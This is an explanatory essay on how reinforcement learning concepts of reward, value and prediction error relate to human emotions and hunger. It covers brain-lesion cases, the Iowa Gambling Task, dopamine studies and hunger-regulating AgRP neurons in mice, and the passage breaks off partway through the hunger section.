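# Human emotions and drives as value functions, and how hunger and addiction mislead them

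## What does it mean to call an emotion or a drive a value function?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that marks an outcome as good or bad. Many such programs also learn a value function, a running estimate of how much reward still lies ahead. Several AI researchers and neuroscientists think that human emotions and bodily drives such as hunger and thirst do a similar job. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who went on to run Safe Superintelligence, put the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*.

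When Patel asked what in machine learning corresponds to an emotion, Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing". A few minutes later he said that the feeling of hunger "is not succeeding in guiding us correctly" now that food is abundant. He later called the human value function "very, very robust", with "a few exceptions around addiction".

Sutskever made these remarks in conversation and hedged them. He was not sure that hunger counts as an emotion. He also gave two versions of the main claim without marking the difference. In one, an emotion is a value function. In the other, emotions *modulate* the value function in some way that evolution has hardcoded. He reached the second version while discussing a brain-damaged man who had lost his emotions and could hardly make a decision. Under the first version, an emotion is itself a forecast, something like the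 fear a person feels on hearing a dog growl. Under the second, an emotion changes what is being forecast. Patel met the same difficulty near the end of the interview, when he wondered whether to call these ancient signals a value function or a reward function, and left the question open. The choice matters because a bad reward function and a bad value function go wrong for different reasons and need different repairs.

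### Reward and value

A reinforcement learner, or agent, is always in some state, such as a position on a chessboard or a room in a house. It takes an action and lands in another state. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens to the agent. A designer can pick any rule. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* that the reward function is "arbitrary". A chess program is rewarded for winning, a squirrel's reward may have to do with getting nuts, and Sutton would say that animals in general are rewarded for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. An agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each state.

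Rewards often come late, and most learners count a late reward for less than an early one. They do this with a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the next step, 0.9 one step later, and about 0.39 on the tenth step. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. Learners don't start out with the true values, so they rely on estimates, which can be wrong.

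In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2023) uses the example of making coffee to distinguish reward from value. Drinking the coffee is the reward. Grinding the beans is almost certainly not pleasant in itself, but it has value because it leads to the coffee. Value also depends on the policy. Going into the kitchen leads to a meal for someone who cooks there, but not for someone who only keeps the car keys there. If the second person takes up cooking, the kitchen's true value to them rises, even though neither the room nor their tastes have changed.

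Sutskever used chess to explain why a value function is useful. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a program may take hundreds of thousands of steps, produce a solution, and receive a single grade, which it then uses to adjust every step it took, so it learns nothing until the end. A chess player who loses a piece can tell before the game is over that the last move was bad, and can immediately mark down that move and whatever led to it. Sutton made the same point to Patel with the example of capturing a piece. The capture raises the player's forecast of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that produced it.

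Sutskever also conceded to Patel that a learner without a value function can do anything that a learner with one can, "just more slowly". On that account, the reward function sets the learner's goal and the value function helps it learn faster. A program that can replay a game a million times can make up for slow learning with more computation, but an animal that had to wait for the final outcome before learning anything about food would probably starve first.

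### A kitchen, a plate and a meal

The standard way to learn values without waiting for the end is temporal-difference learning, the subject of Sutton's doctoral thesis. After each step the learner compares what it expected with what it now has reason to expect. The gap is the prediction error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state the learner has just left, r is the reward it received on the way, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it has reached. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error, called the learning rate:

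V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a hungry person walks into a kitchen, finds a plate of food and eats it. Eating brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode; nothing else brings any reward. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let the values of both states start at 0.

At the first meal, moving from the kitchen to the plate brings no reward, and the learner still estimates the plate's value at 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the kitchen's value doesn't change. Then the person eats and gets a reward of 1. The estimate was 0, so the error is 1, and the plate's value goes up by half of that, to 0.5.

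At the second meal, seeing the plate produces a positive error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the kitchen's value to 0.225. Eating now produces an error of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the plate's value to 0.75. Later meals update both values in the same way.

| Meal | Error on reaching the plate | Kitchen's value afterwards | Error on eating | Plate's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
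| Before any meal | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| After very many | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The kitchen ends up with a value of 0.9, although being in the kitchen has never brought any reward. Eating brings a reward of 1 at every meal, but the error on eating shrinks towards zero, so the person learns nothing from a meal they fully expect. If, after long training, the dog gets to the plate first one day, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and the plate's value drops from 1 to 0.5.

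Haas borrows an example of the same logic from Sutton. On Monday, a weather forecaster predicts a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday. On Tuesday, the forecaster lowers the prediction to 60 per cent, and can already adjust Monday's forecasting method to give a lower chance, without waiting to see whether it rains.

Values alone do not make anyone act. In one common design, called actor-critic, the critic learns the values, the actor holds the policy, and the critic's prediction error trains both. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat what it just did, and a negative error makes it less likely. So the error of 0.45 at the second meal raises the kitchen's value and also strengthens the habit of walking over to the plate. Anything that distorts the error will therefore affect both the person's expectations and their habits.

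The temporal-difference algorithm resembles animal learning partly by design. Andrew Barto, Sutton's doctoral supervisor and long-time collaborator, explained in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm came out of animal learning theory, in which predictors of reward act as rewards themselves. Data on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, are stronger evidence of a resemblance because, as Barto says, they did not exist when he and Sutton were working. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine-producing cells in monkeys. At first, the cells fired in response to an unexpected drop of juice. With training, many of them stopped responding to the juice and fired at the light that came before it, and when the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate. The errors in the kitchen example follow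 the same pattern.

Haas sees findings like these as good reason to think that reinforcement learning captures something about minds, but allows that it may be only a very useful framework for describing them. Either way, the monkey recordings concern an error signal, and they do not settle whether a feeling such as fear or hunger is a value, a reward or something else.

### Fitness, welfare, reward and value

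Unlike machines, animals have no designer to supply their reward function. Haas takes up the resulting puzzle, which Juechems and Summerfield named the paradox of reward in 2019. An animal doesn't receive points from the outside world, as a player does in a video game, so it has to turn sensations like the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace into good or bad. Inherited circuits that convert sensations into pleasure and displeasure could explain basic cases like food and water. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also set goals for themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. Haas stays agnostic about the mechanism. If Juechems and Summerfield are right, part of the human reward function is learned, and the line between innate reward and learned value is less clear in people than in the kitchen example.

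For food, at least, inherited circuits must determine much of what an animal finds rewarding. Natural selection in effect shaped these circuits for evolutionary fitness by keeping the ones whose owners left more descendants. No animal can sense its future descendants, and few can tell directly how nourishing a food is, but an animal can taste sweetness. A circuit that makes sweet things rewarding to a hungry animal uses sweetness as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for nourishment. This proxy works well where sweet things are mostly ripe fruit. People also learn to value kitchens, plates and the smell of bread, and this learned value builds on the innate reward.

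Fitness is different from a person's own welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. A couple who use contraception all their lives and have no biological descendants may live very well. A heart attack at sixty-five, when the person's children have long since grown up, does the person great harm but reduces fitness very little. A taste for dangerous contests over status could raise a young man's fitness, by giving him more children on average, while making his life shorter and more frightening. Selection favours whatever raises fitness, and it promotes welfare only when doing so also raises fitness.

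Whether a drive is misleading depends on the standard used to judge it. A craving that causes disease in old age is hardly a fault if the standard is evolutionary fitness, but it may be a serious one if the standard is welfare. Sutskever did not specify a standard, but people who complain that hunger guides them badly are normally concerned about their health and comfort, not their reproductive success.

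### How the guidance can fail

If we treat welfare as the target, innate reward is supposed to track welfare, learned value is supposed to track reward, and the prediction error is supposed to correct learned value when it doesn't match reward. Each of these can fail while the other two work properly.

A reward can fail to match what is good for the learner. Suppose the food on the plate is sweet but bad for the person who eats it. Eating it still brings a reward of 1, so the plate's value still climbs to 1 and the kitchen's to 0.9. Both values forecast the reward accurately, so the errors go to zero and further meals teach the learner nothing. The learner will keep eating badly unless somebody changes the reward function or the food.

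Discounting can have much the same effect even when the harm does eventually hurt. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 that arrives on the hundredth step has a present value of about 0.03, far less than the pleasure of the meal. Although the reward function includes the harm, this case still belongs with off-target rewards, because the learner is again pursuing its objective faithfully and that objective differs from the person's good.

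The value can also be wrong when the reward is accurate. Suppose that after long training the cook switches to a blander dish with a reward of 0.2. Until the first bite, the learner still values the plate at 1. The bite gives an error of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the plate's value falls to 0.6. The kitchen's value is still 0.9 at the end of that meal and falls to 0.72 only on the next visit. For a while the person enters the kitchen expecting better food than they will get, but each meal narrows the gap.

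Experience does not always correct a wrong value, however. Someone who once became ill in the kitchen and now avoids it never has the pleasant surprises there that would raise the low estimate. A value that is too low can therefore last for years, whereas learners tend to discover that a value is too high because they keep going back.

Finally, the learning signal itself can be corrupted. Suppose something in the food acts directly on the learning process, so that the error on eating can never fall below 0.5, however well the person predicts the meal. The first two meals raise the plate's value to 0.5 and then 0.75, as before. At the third, the true error is 0.25, but the learner registers 0.5 and the value goes to 1. At the fourth, the true error is zero, but the value goes to 1.25. The reward is still 1 each time, yet the value keeps rising by 0.25 with every meal and never settles, so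 more experience makes the estimate less accurate. The same false error trains the actor, so the habit of eating from that plate grows along with the estimate.

These faults can be hard to tell apart from a learner's values and choices alone. If the floor of 0.5 is replaced with a fixed bonus of 0.5 added to every error on eating, the plate's value settles at 1.5, as it would if the food were 50% more rewarding. To find out whether the food was too rewarding or the error signal was corrupt, an observer would have to measure the reward separately, for example by asking the person how good the meal was or by looking in the brain. The faults can also occur together, and in people they may well do so more often than not.

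### Where hunger fits

While discussing value functions, Sutskever gave hunger as an example of emotions making mistakes. In the terms above, hunger is an awkward example because it changes the reward, while the learner's forecasting can stay the same. The plate is worth 1 to someone who has not eaten since morning and perhaps 0.1 to someone who has just finished dinner. A drive, in this sense, is a state that grows with a bodily need and changes what counts as rewarding, so it is part of the reward function or an input to it.

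Medical Xpress (2021), a science news site, reported on a *Nature* study of AgRP neurons, brain cells that drive hunger, in mice. Activity in these cells feels bad to the mouse. When a food cue quiets them, the relief is rewarding enough to improve learning. The researcher Bradford Lowell concluded that animals eat because they have learned that eating reduces this activity, and he thinks thirst works in a similar way through another set of neurons. On this reading, the unpleasantness is innate, and the mouse has to learn how to relieve it.

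Even so, learning affects hunger. The relief that Medical Xpress describes comes with the cue, which can quiet the cells before any food has reached the stomach, much as the sight of the plate produces an error of 0.45 at the second meal before anyone has eaten. Hunger may also change how much a person relies on learned values. In *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, van Swieten and Manohar distinguish two systems for making decisions. The model-based system plans using an understanding of the world, while the model-free system learns only which choices have brought reward, as the learner in the kitchen does. They found that hungry people relied more on the model-free system. A planner who hears that the cook has switched to the bland dish can lower the value of the kitchen immediately, whereas a model-free learner has to taste the dish first.

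When hunger misleads someone who has plenty of food, "a misleading learned signal" describes only one possible fault. The person may have learned to expect too much from a certain shop or time of day, which would be a fault in the value function. But if sweet and fatty food is intensely rewarding to a hungry person regardless of what it does to the arteries, the fault is innate, and Patel's other term, "reward function", describes it better.

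Hunger also fits the simple scheme poorly because reinforcement learning is about maximizing, while hunger normally subsides once the body has had enough. A learner with a fixed reward of 1 for eating would keep eating as long as there was food. The preference for maximizing came from Harry Klopf, whose ideas started the whole project. Barto recalled to Communications of the ACM that Klopf thought homeostasis, or keeping a quantity such as body temperature or blood sugar near a set level, was the wrong way to understand living things.

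## Do emotions do the work of a value function in people?

Sutskever's main evidence for tying emotion to value was the brain-damaged man he described to Patel. In his telling, the man had lost all emotion through "a stroke or an accident". He could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name the man or his source. The closest match is a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot is almost certainly the patient called EVR in a 1985 case report by Paul Eslinger and Damasio.

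### What happened to Elliot

In his thirties, Elliot had a benign brain tumour that had grown to the size of a small orange by the time his doctors found it. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal-lobe tissue it had damaged. The damage was worst in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and inner part of the frontal lobes, and was more extensive on the right side than the left.

Back at work, Elliot could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance. Eslinger and Damasio also described him taking hours to choose a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans. The detail about the socks may be a later embellishment of accounts like these. Elliot's financial decisions were as bad as Sutskever remembered. He ignored his friends' warnings, put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt.

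Sutskever's version exaggerates the loss of emotion. In many hours of conversation, Damasio never saw Elliot sad or impatient, but Elliot had a quiet sense of humour, and on rare occasions he got angry and then calmed down at once. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that subjects which used to move him no longer did. Damasio had by then studied twelve patients with similar damage, and he reported flat feeling together with bad decisions in all of them. Later findings are more mixed. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes experiments in which such patients reported normal moods when researchers tried to induce them, and normal regret after gambling losses. Many of these patients are also irritable, so they do not lack emotion.

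Elliot's reasoning was excellent. He could think of as many solutions to an awkward social situation as healthy people could, and he was better than they were at considering the consequences of an action. At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio suspected that Elliot could no longer assign different values to different options, which made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". In reinforcement learning terms, Elliot still had a good model of what each action would lead to, but he could no longer usefully estimate how good the result would be.

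This account doesn't explain everything Elliot did. A program whose options all have the same value picks one at random and moves on, so flat values alone don't explain an afternoon spent on filing. Elliot may also have lost the sense of when a choice isn't worth more thought. Flat values also don't explain why he rushed into a ruinous partnership and a brief second marriage. Those decisions look more like the result of wrong values, or of heavy discounting of the future. Schneider and Koenigs cite an experiment in which patients with ventromedial damage discounted delayed rewards unusually steeply.

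### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

Damasio's own explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or a tight stomach, and the prefrontal cortex comes to associate that reaction with that kind of situation. When the person later considers a similar choice, the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, set off a version of the old reaction. Brain areas that monitor the body detect the change, which marks the option as bad before the person has weighed any pros and cons. With experience, the brain can produce the same pattern of activity in those areas without the bodily reaction, through what Damasio calls an "as if" mechanism. A marker can also work without the person noticing any feeling, and Damasio thinks this is the source of intuition.

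A somatic marker is very like a learned value because it comes from past outcomes and arrives early enough to influence the next choice. Damasio made a related comparison with worker bumblebees, which learn in as few as three visits to prefer flowers of the colour that has held nectar. He cited a model by Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski in which one simple reward signal in the bee's brain is enough to produce that preference.

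To study the patients' decisions in the laboratory, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa invented a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
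|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tend to start with A and B, which pay more, and gradually move to C and D. As they learn, they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, which experimenters can measure as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't show this warning response. According to Schneider and Koenigs, later studies have confirmed the patients' poor play.

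Bechara and Damasio proposed that the ventromedial region is critical for emotion at the prospect of losing money but not for emotion at the loss itself. If they are right, the patients still feel a punishment when it happens but can't feel the emotion that normally precedes it, so they have a working reward function without a working value function. This is about the strongest support that brain damage could give Sutskever's comparison.

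The best-known claim about the game is that unconscious bodily signals guide people before conscious knowledge does. Bechara and colleagues drew this conclusion from a 1997 experiment with ten healthy players and six patients. The researchers interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask the players what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could say which decks were bad, they had begun to sweat when about to choose from them, and to avoid them. Three of the ten never worked out the rules but still chose well.

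Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged that conclusion in 2004. They suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew, so they repeated the game with healthy people and asked detailed questions about each deck. Players who chose well could nearly always say enough to justify their choices, and they often favoured the good decks more reliably in their answers than in their play. So healthy players do not need unconscious markers to choose well. Their sweating may reflect a conscious belief that a deck is dangerous.

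Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that a somatic marker does not have to be unconscious. They also pointed out that three of the six patients in the 1997 experiment had worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them. Maia and McClelland had tested only healthy people, so their results don't address this observation. Three patients are not many, but they showed the same gap between knowing and choosing as Elliot.

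The patients' play may also have a less emotional explanation. In the original order of the cards, the bad decks look good at first, so every player has to unlearn an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2005 that patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people when the penalties came early enough to prevent that preference from forming. The patients may therefore have trouble reversing a value once they have learned it. Other experiments that Schneider and Koenigs review suggest a broader problem with valuation. Patients gave inconsistent answers about which foods or colours they preferred, and they kept choosing foods they had already eaten their fill of.

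Those tests involve little emotion. They are good evidence that the ventromedial cortex helps people to value things, but not that it does so through feelings. The same injury could impair both feeling and valuation without one impairment causing the other.

### Dopamine and surprise

In 1996 Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, who had worked on the bee model, argued that dopamine cells in mammals broadcast the temporal-difference error δ. This would explain why the dopamine cells of Schultz's monkeys stopped responding to juice the monkeys expected. Kishida and Sands (2021) write in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value* that the timing and size of the cells' bursts and pauses in animals fit this theory well. Brain scans show a similar pattern in human regions with many dopamine connections.

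Direct measurements in people are harder to explain. In an earlier study, Kishida and other colleagues measured dopamine release in the striatum, a region central to learning from reward, while patients with Parkinson's disease played a stock-market game during brain surgery. The players bet a share of their money on the market before seeing it rise or fall. When they had bet nearly everything, dopamine rose after good surprises and fell after bad ones. The response shrank with smaller bets and reversed with the smallest. For someone who has bet very little, a rising market is mostly a missed opportunity, and the dopamine signal seemed to combine what had happened with what could have happened, which looks a lot like regret and relief. The simple learner in the kitchen has no comparable signal because it never considers the action it didn't take.

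Since 2022, several groups have questioned whether dopamine signals a prediction error. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) argued that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find what caused it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one of their tests, mice received sugar water at random times. The dopamine response grew as the mice got used to this, which a prediction-error signal should not do. Luke Coddington and colleagues (2023) studied mice learning a new task and concluded that dopamine adjusts how fast an animal learns from its actions, which would tie it to the learning rate α instead of the error δ. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) reported a dopamine signal in one part of the striatum that tracked how unexpected an action was in a given situation, regardless of the reward it brought. Such a signal could let an animal form habits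 without learning the value of its actions.

Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025), who defend the prediction-error account, trained mice to expect a reward after a smell and then added free rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the smell fell, but it fell much less when a different smell announced the extra rewards. A temporal-difference learner that also tracked the time between trials reproduced both results, whereas the backward-looking model of Jeong and colleagues did not. Prediction error remains a good account of many dopamine cells in simple tasks, but it no longer looks like a complete account of dopamine.

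### Happiness as a trail of surprises

Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) linked prediction errors to feelings. They had 26 people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and every few trials asked them how happy they were at that moment. This equation fitted the answers well:

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over every trial j up to the current trial t. CR is the amount the person got by taking a sure option, EV is the average payoff of a gamble they accepted, and RPE is the gamble's result minus that average. The forgetting factor γ makes older trials count for less. The researchers estimated the weights w from the ratings.

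Suppose that w₁ and w₂ are 0.5, w₃ is 1 and γ is 0.5. A coin flip for £6 or nothing has an average payoff of £3. Winning it adds 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 4.5 to happiness, and losing it adds 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 3 = −1.5. A sure £6 adds 0.5 × 6 = 3. Two trials later, the 4.5 from winning has shrunk to 4.5 × 0.5² ≈ 1.1.

In the real data, surprises also affected happiness more than expectations did, so the same result feels better to someone who expected less, although expecting more feels better until the result arrives. Total winnings made little difference. More than 18,000 people played a version of the game on their phones, and the equation fitted their ratings too. Bastien Blain and Rutledge (2020) later used a task in which players had to learn the odds as they played. Players' happiness depended on how unlikely a win had seemed, and the size of the prize hardly mattered.

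The stakes were small, and happiness with a marriage or a career may not work the same way. Still, Rutledge's equation suggests that momentary happiness behaves much more like a fading record of prediction errors than like a value function. In the kitchen, value rises with every meal while the error on eating shrinks. If happiness followed value, the thousandth meal would be the happiest. Under the equation, the first meal makes the person happier than the thousandth, although a fully expected meal still adds a little happiness, as the sure £6 does.

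### Four places for an emotion in the equations

Emotions can be read as rewards and punishments. Rolls, in *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion*, defines them as states that rewards and punishers elicit, including frustration when an expected reward doesn't come and relief when a pain stops. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, explains the variety of emotions partly by which reward or punisher is involved and whether the person can do anything about it. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, goes further and suggests that emotions are themselves rewarding or punishing. He cites a simulation by Marinier and Laird in which an agent with simple emotions learned faster than one that received no feedback until it reached its goal. But a value function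 also provides early feedback, so the simulation can't show whether an emotion is a reward or a value function.

Emotions also behave like learned values. Sotala gives the example of someone who is assaulted and later feels afraid at the thought of walking down the same street. He also describes a person afraid of snakes who starts refusing trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about any situation where someone might invite them there. The fear moves backwards from the snake to whatever tends to come before it, just as value moved from the plate to the kitchen.

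Psychologists who study appraisal emphasise the judgment that comes before an emotion. They hold that sadness comes from judging that something valuable is gone for good, and that events with nothing physical in common can lead to that judgment. Sotala points out that a learner needs to know which situations to treat alike, and compares this with a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program came to represent screens with similar value as close together even when they looked different. Emotions that group situations in this way can mislead by putting one in the wrong group, as when a nervous employee takes a friendly question from the boss as a threat.

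Another reading, which Sutskever reached when he said that emotions modulate the value function, is that an emotion changes the learner's settings. In some of the computer models that *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* covers, a measure of well-being determines whether an agent sticks with what works or tries something new. In *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, feeling good or bad depends on whether the brain's expectations are coming to fit what it senses better or worse, and the feeling helps regulate how uncertain the brain should be about its beliefs.

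A single episode can involve all of these. When a dog growls at someone, the fear is unpleasant in itself, forecasts a bite, groups this dog with other dangers and crowds out other thoughts. A pill that removed the fear but not the dog would show the difference between fear as a punishment and fear as a forecast. It would solve the problem if the person was trying to avoid the fear itself, but if the fear was a forecast, the person would lose useful information and might get bitten.

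People sometimes act to get rid of an emotion. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* (2026) gives the example of Ada, who feels ashamed after an argument. She drops her plan to watch television and looks for a way to stop the feeling. When a walk doesn't help, drinking becomes an option. Her shame changes which actions she considers, and it is also the punishment she wants to escape.

### Values as feelings attached to ideas

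Sotala wanted to tell AI designers what their systems should learn when they learn human values. He proposes that human values are concepts that encode the brain's value function by carrying affect, a good or bad feeling that varies with the situation. If time with friends has often been rewarding, the idea of friendship comes to feel good in itself. He uses liking rather than wanting to identify what people value, because his intuition is that a compulsion people don't enjoy is not much of a value.

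Part of the definition doesn't fit reinforcement learning well. If the kitchen stops serving food, its value should fall to zero with repeated disappointment. Sotala allows for this, but he also says some concepts stay valuable after the original reward has gone. In a strict value function, such a concept would be an estimate that experience has failed to correct. Alternatively, it may have become a reward in its own right, as Juechems and Summerfield suggest personal goals do. A machine that learned only from a person's present feelings could not easily distinguish a mistaken estimate from something the person cares about.

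Sotala acknowledges that his framework is not specific enough to make new predictions. He also notes that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring whatever does the most good overall. His framework would not have predicted this finding, which suggests that at least some of what people value doesn't depend much on affect.

*Emotions as computations* (Emanuel and Eldar, 2023) reviews the causes and effects of different emotions and concludes that emotions help to evaluate states, actions and uncertain prospects. Pleasure and pain evaluate outcomes, while happiness and sadness help people learn to predict them. Frustration and contentment guide a person's own actions, and anger and gratitude guide other people's. Desire and hope go with planning for a good outcome that may not happen, and fear and anxiety go with planning to avoid a bad one.

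This account is more plausible than one that gives every emotion the same role, and it agrees with Rutledge's finding that happiness is associated with surprise. But it may be too neat, since everyday emotions overlap and the pairs leave out disgust, boredom and love. Emanuel and Eldar also treat moods as running averages of momentary emotions. One objection, raised in the online guide *Emotion*, is that moods often seem to change more abruptly than an average would.

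### Does the brain compute values at all?

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) argue that the brain may not, by default, score options on a single scale and choose the highest, although most of this work assumes it does. Many neurons become more active as an option gets better, but their activity could reflect something that goes along with value, such as attention or the animal's next action. People often choose by rules of thumb, such as taking the flat with the shorter commute, without giving either flat an overall score. An animal can also learn a policy directly, by becoming more likely to repeat actions that work out well, without storing an estimate of what each action is worth.

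Other researchers have evidence that values do affect choices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's group showed in 2020 that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area damaged in Elliot, could predictably bias monkeys' choices between juices. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients with ventromedial damage who preferred X to Y and Y to Z but did not reliably prefer X to Z, as if they had lost a common scale for comparing options. In another experiment, such patients had trouble learning which deck of cards paid better but could still learn which of two hand movements did. The brain may therefore both learn actions directly, as Hayden and Niv suggest, and assign values to things. Their argument also allows for a critic that trains the actor but plays no part in the choice itself. An emotion could still convey the critic's evaluation, but only after the person had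 acted.

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav takes nearly the opposite view. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, Hadi's (2026) notes on one of his talks, reports his claim that people do everything because they expect to feel better, or less bad. Shenhav thinks there must be one scale of value, because otherwise something else in the brain would have to decide between the scales. At the talk, Rosa Cao asked whether this was just reinforcement learning that maximizes feeling. Shenhav partly agreed, but said that people evaluate the few outcomes that come to mind and have no ready-made value for every situation. He also thinks that people rarely misjudge how an outcome would feel and more often misjudge which outcome they will get. If so, many apparent errors of value are errors in a person's model of the world.

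### Which emotions fit

Fear, hope and dread are the emotions most like a value function. They come before the outcome, attach to learned cues, and push a person towards or away from something. Some fears are not learned, though, such as the fear of a sudden loud noise. Physical pain and pleasure are closer to rewards, and disappointment and relief are closer to prediction errors. A lasting mood looks more like a general setting, because it can affect how a person judges things unrelated to its cause.

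Anger and gratitude fit less well. A value function estimates the learner's own future reward, whereas an angry person is often trying to change what somebody else will do next time. Guilt also fits less well when it leads people to give up more in making amends than they will ever get back.

Grief may be the hardest case for the value function view. A woman who has nursed her husband through a long illness has had months to adjust her expectations, so by the equation for δ, his death should produce only a small error, yet the day he dies can still be the worst of her life. A low estimate of the value of the years ahead would explain the pain better, but for most people grief eases even though the loss is permanent.

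## How does hunger turn a bodily need into reward and learned value?

Hunger is easier to study than grief because researchers can measure the bodily need behind it and switch on and off some of the brain cells that produce it.

The brain gets much of its information about food reserves from hormones. Fat cells release leptin, so blood levels of leptin fall when an animal loses fat. *Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* describes how ghrelin, from the stomach, rises during a fast and falls after eating, while insulin and several gut hormones suppress eating. One of these gut hormones, cholecystokinin, is released when food reaches the gut and helps end the meal. Another, peptide YY, peaks an hour or two after a meal and stays high for hours, according to *Research Advances of Neuroregulatory Effects of Dietary Polyphenols on Obesity Complications*.

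Many of these signals act on AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Bradford Lowell thinks animals eat to reduce the activity of these neurons. Ghrelin excites them and leptin and insulin inhibit them, so they become more active as an animal goes without food. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015) found that the cells fired five times as fast in the afternoon as in the morning, even in mice with food always available, because the mice had built up a calorie deficit during the day. Stimulating these cells makes a full mouse eat voraciously, and destroying them makes an adult mouse starve. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that appetite drugs imitating gut hormones quiet the same cells in mice.

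### Relief before the first bite

The AgRP neurons quieten when a hungry mouse detects food, mostly before it starts eating. Researchers had long assumed that they quietened gradually as nutrients reached the blood. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this by giving mice a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active and measuring the light through an optical fibre. After an overnight fast, each mouse got a pellet of ordinary chow. The signal began to fall at once and was down 37 per cent after five minutes. About 96 per cent of the fall came before the first bite. Neither a rubber stopper of similar size nor chow given to a mouse that was already full had much effect.

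Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54 per cent in hungry mice and 24 per cent in full ones. When hungry mice could see and smell the peanut butter in a container but not eat it, the signal still fell by 39 per cent within two minutes. When the peanut butter was hidden under the cage, where the mice could only smell it, the signal fell by 12 per cent, and this drop had disappeared eight minutes later. If the researchers took the chow away before the mouse had eaten much, the signal climbed back over several minutes.

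So the cells respond both to the state of the body and to how much relief the available food is likely to bring. Some of this prediction may be innate, since the mice reacted to chocolate the first time they encountered it. By the fourth time they reacted more than twice as fast, so experience matters too.

The early relief doesn't last unless calories follow. *Nutritive, post-ingestive signals are the primary regulators of AgRP neuron activity* (2017) distinguishes a fast, brief response to the sight and smell of food from a slower, lasting response to calories. The early relief may also be incomplete, since in recordings by Mandelblat-Cerf and colleagues, firing dropped when food arrived but stayed higher than in a full mouse.

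Even so, it is odd that a mouse still eats if most of the relief has already come. One explanation relies on hunger being unpleasant. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reported that mice avoided activation of their AgRP neurons. Chen and colleagues suggested that a mouse that finds food but doesn't eat it learns that the bad feeling soon comes back.

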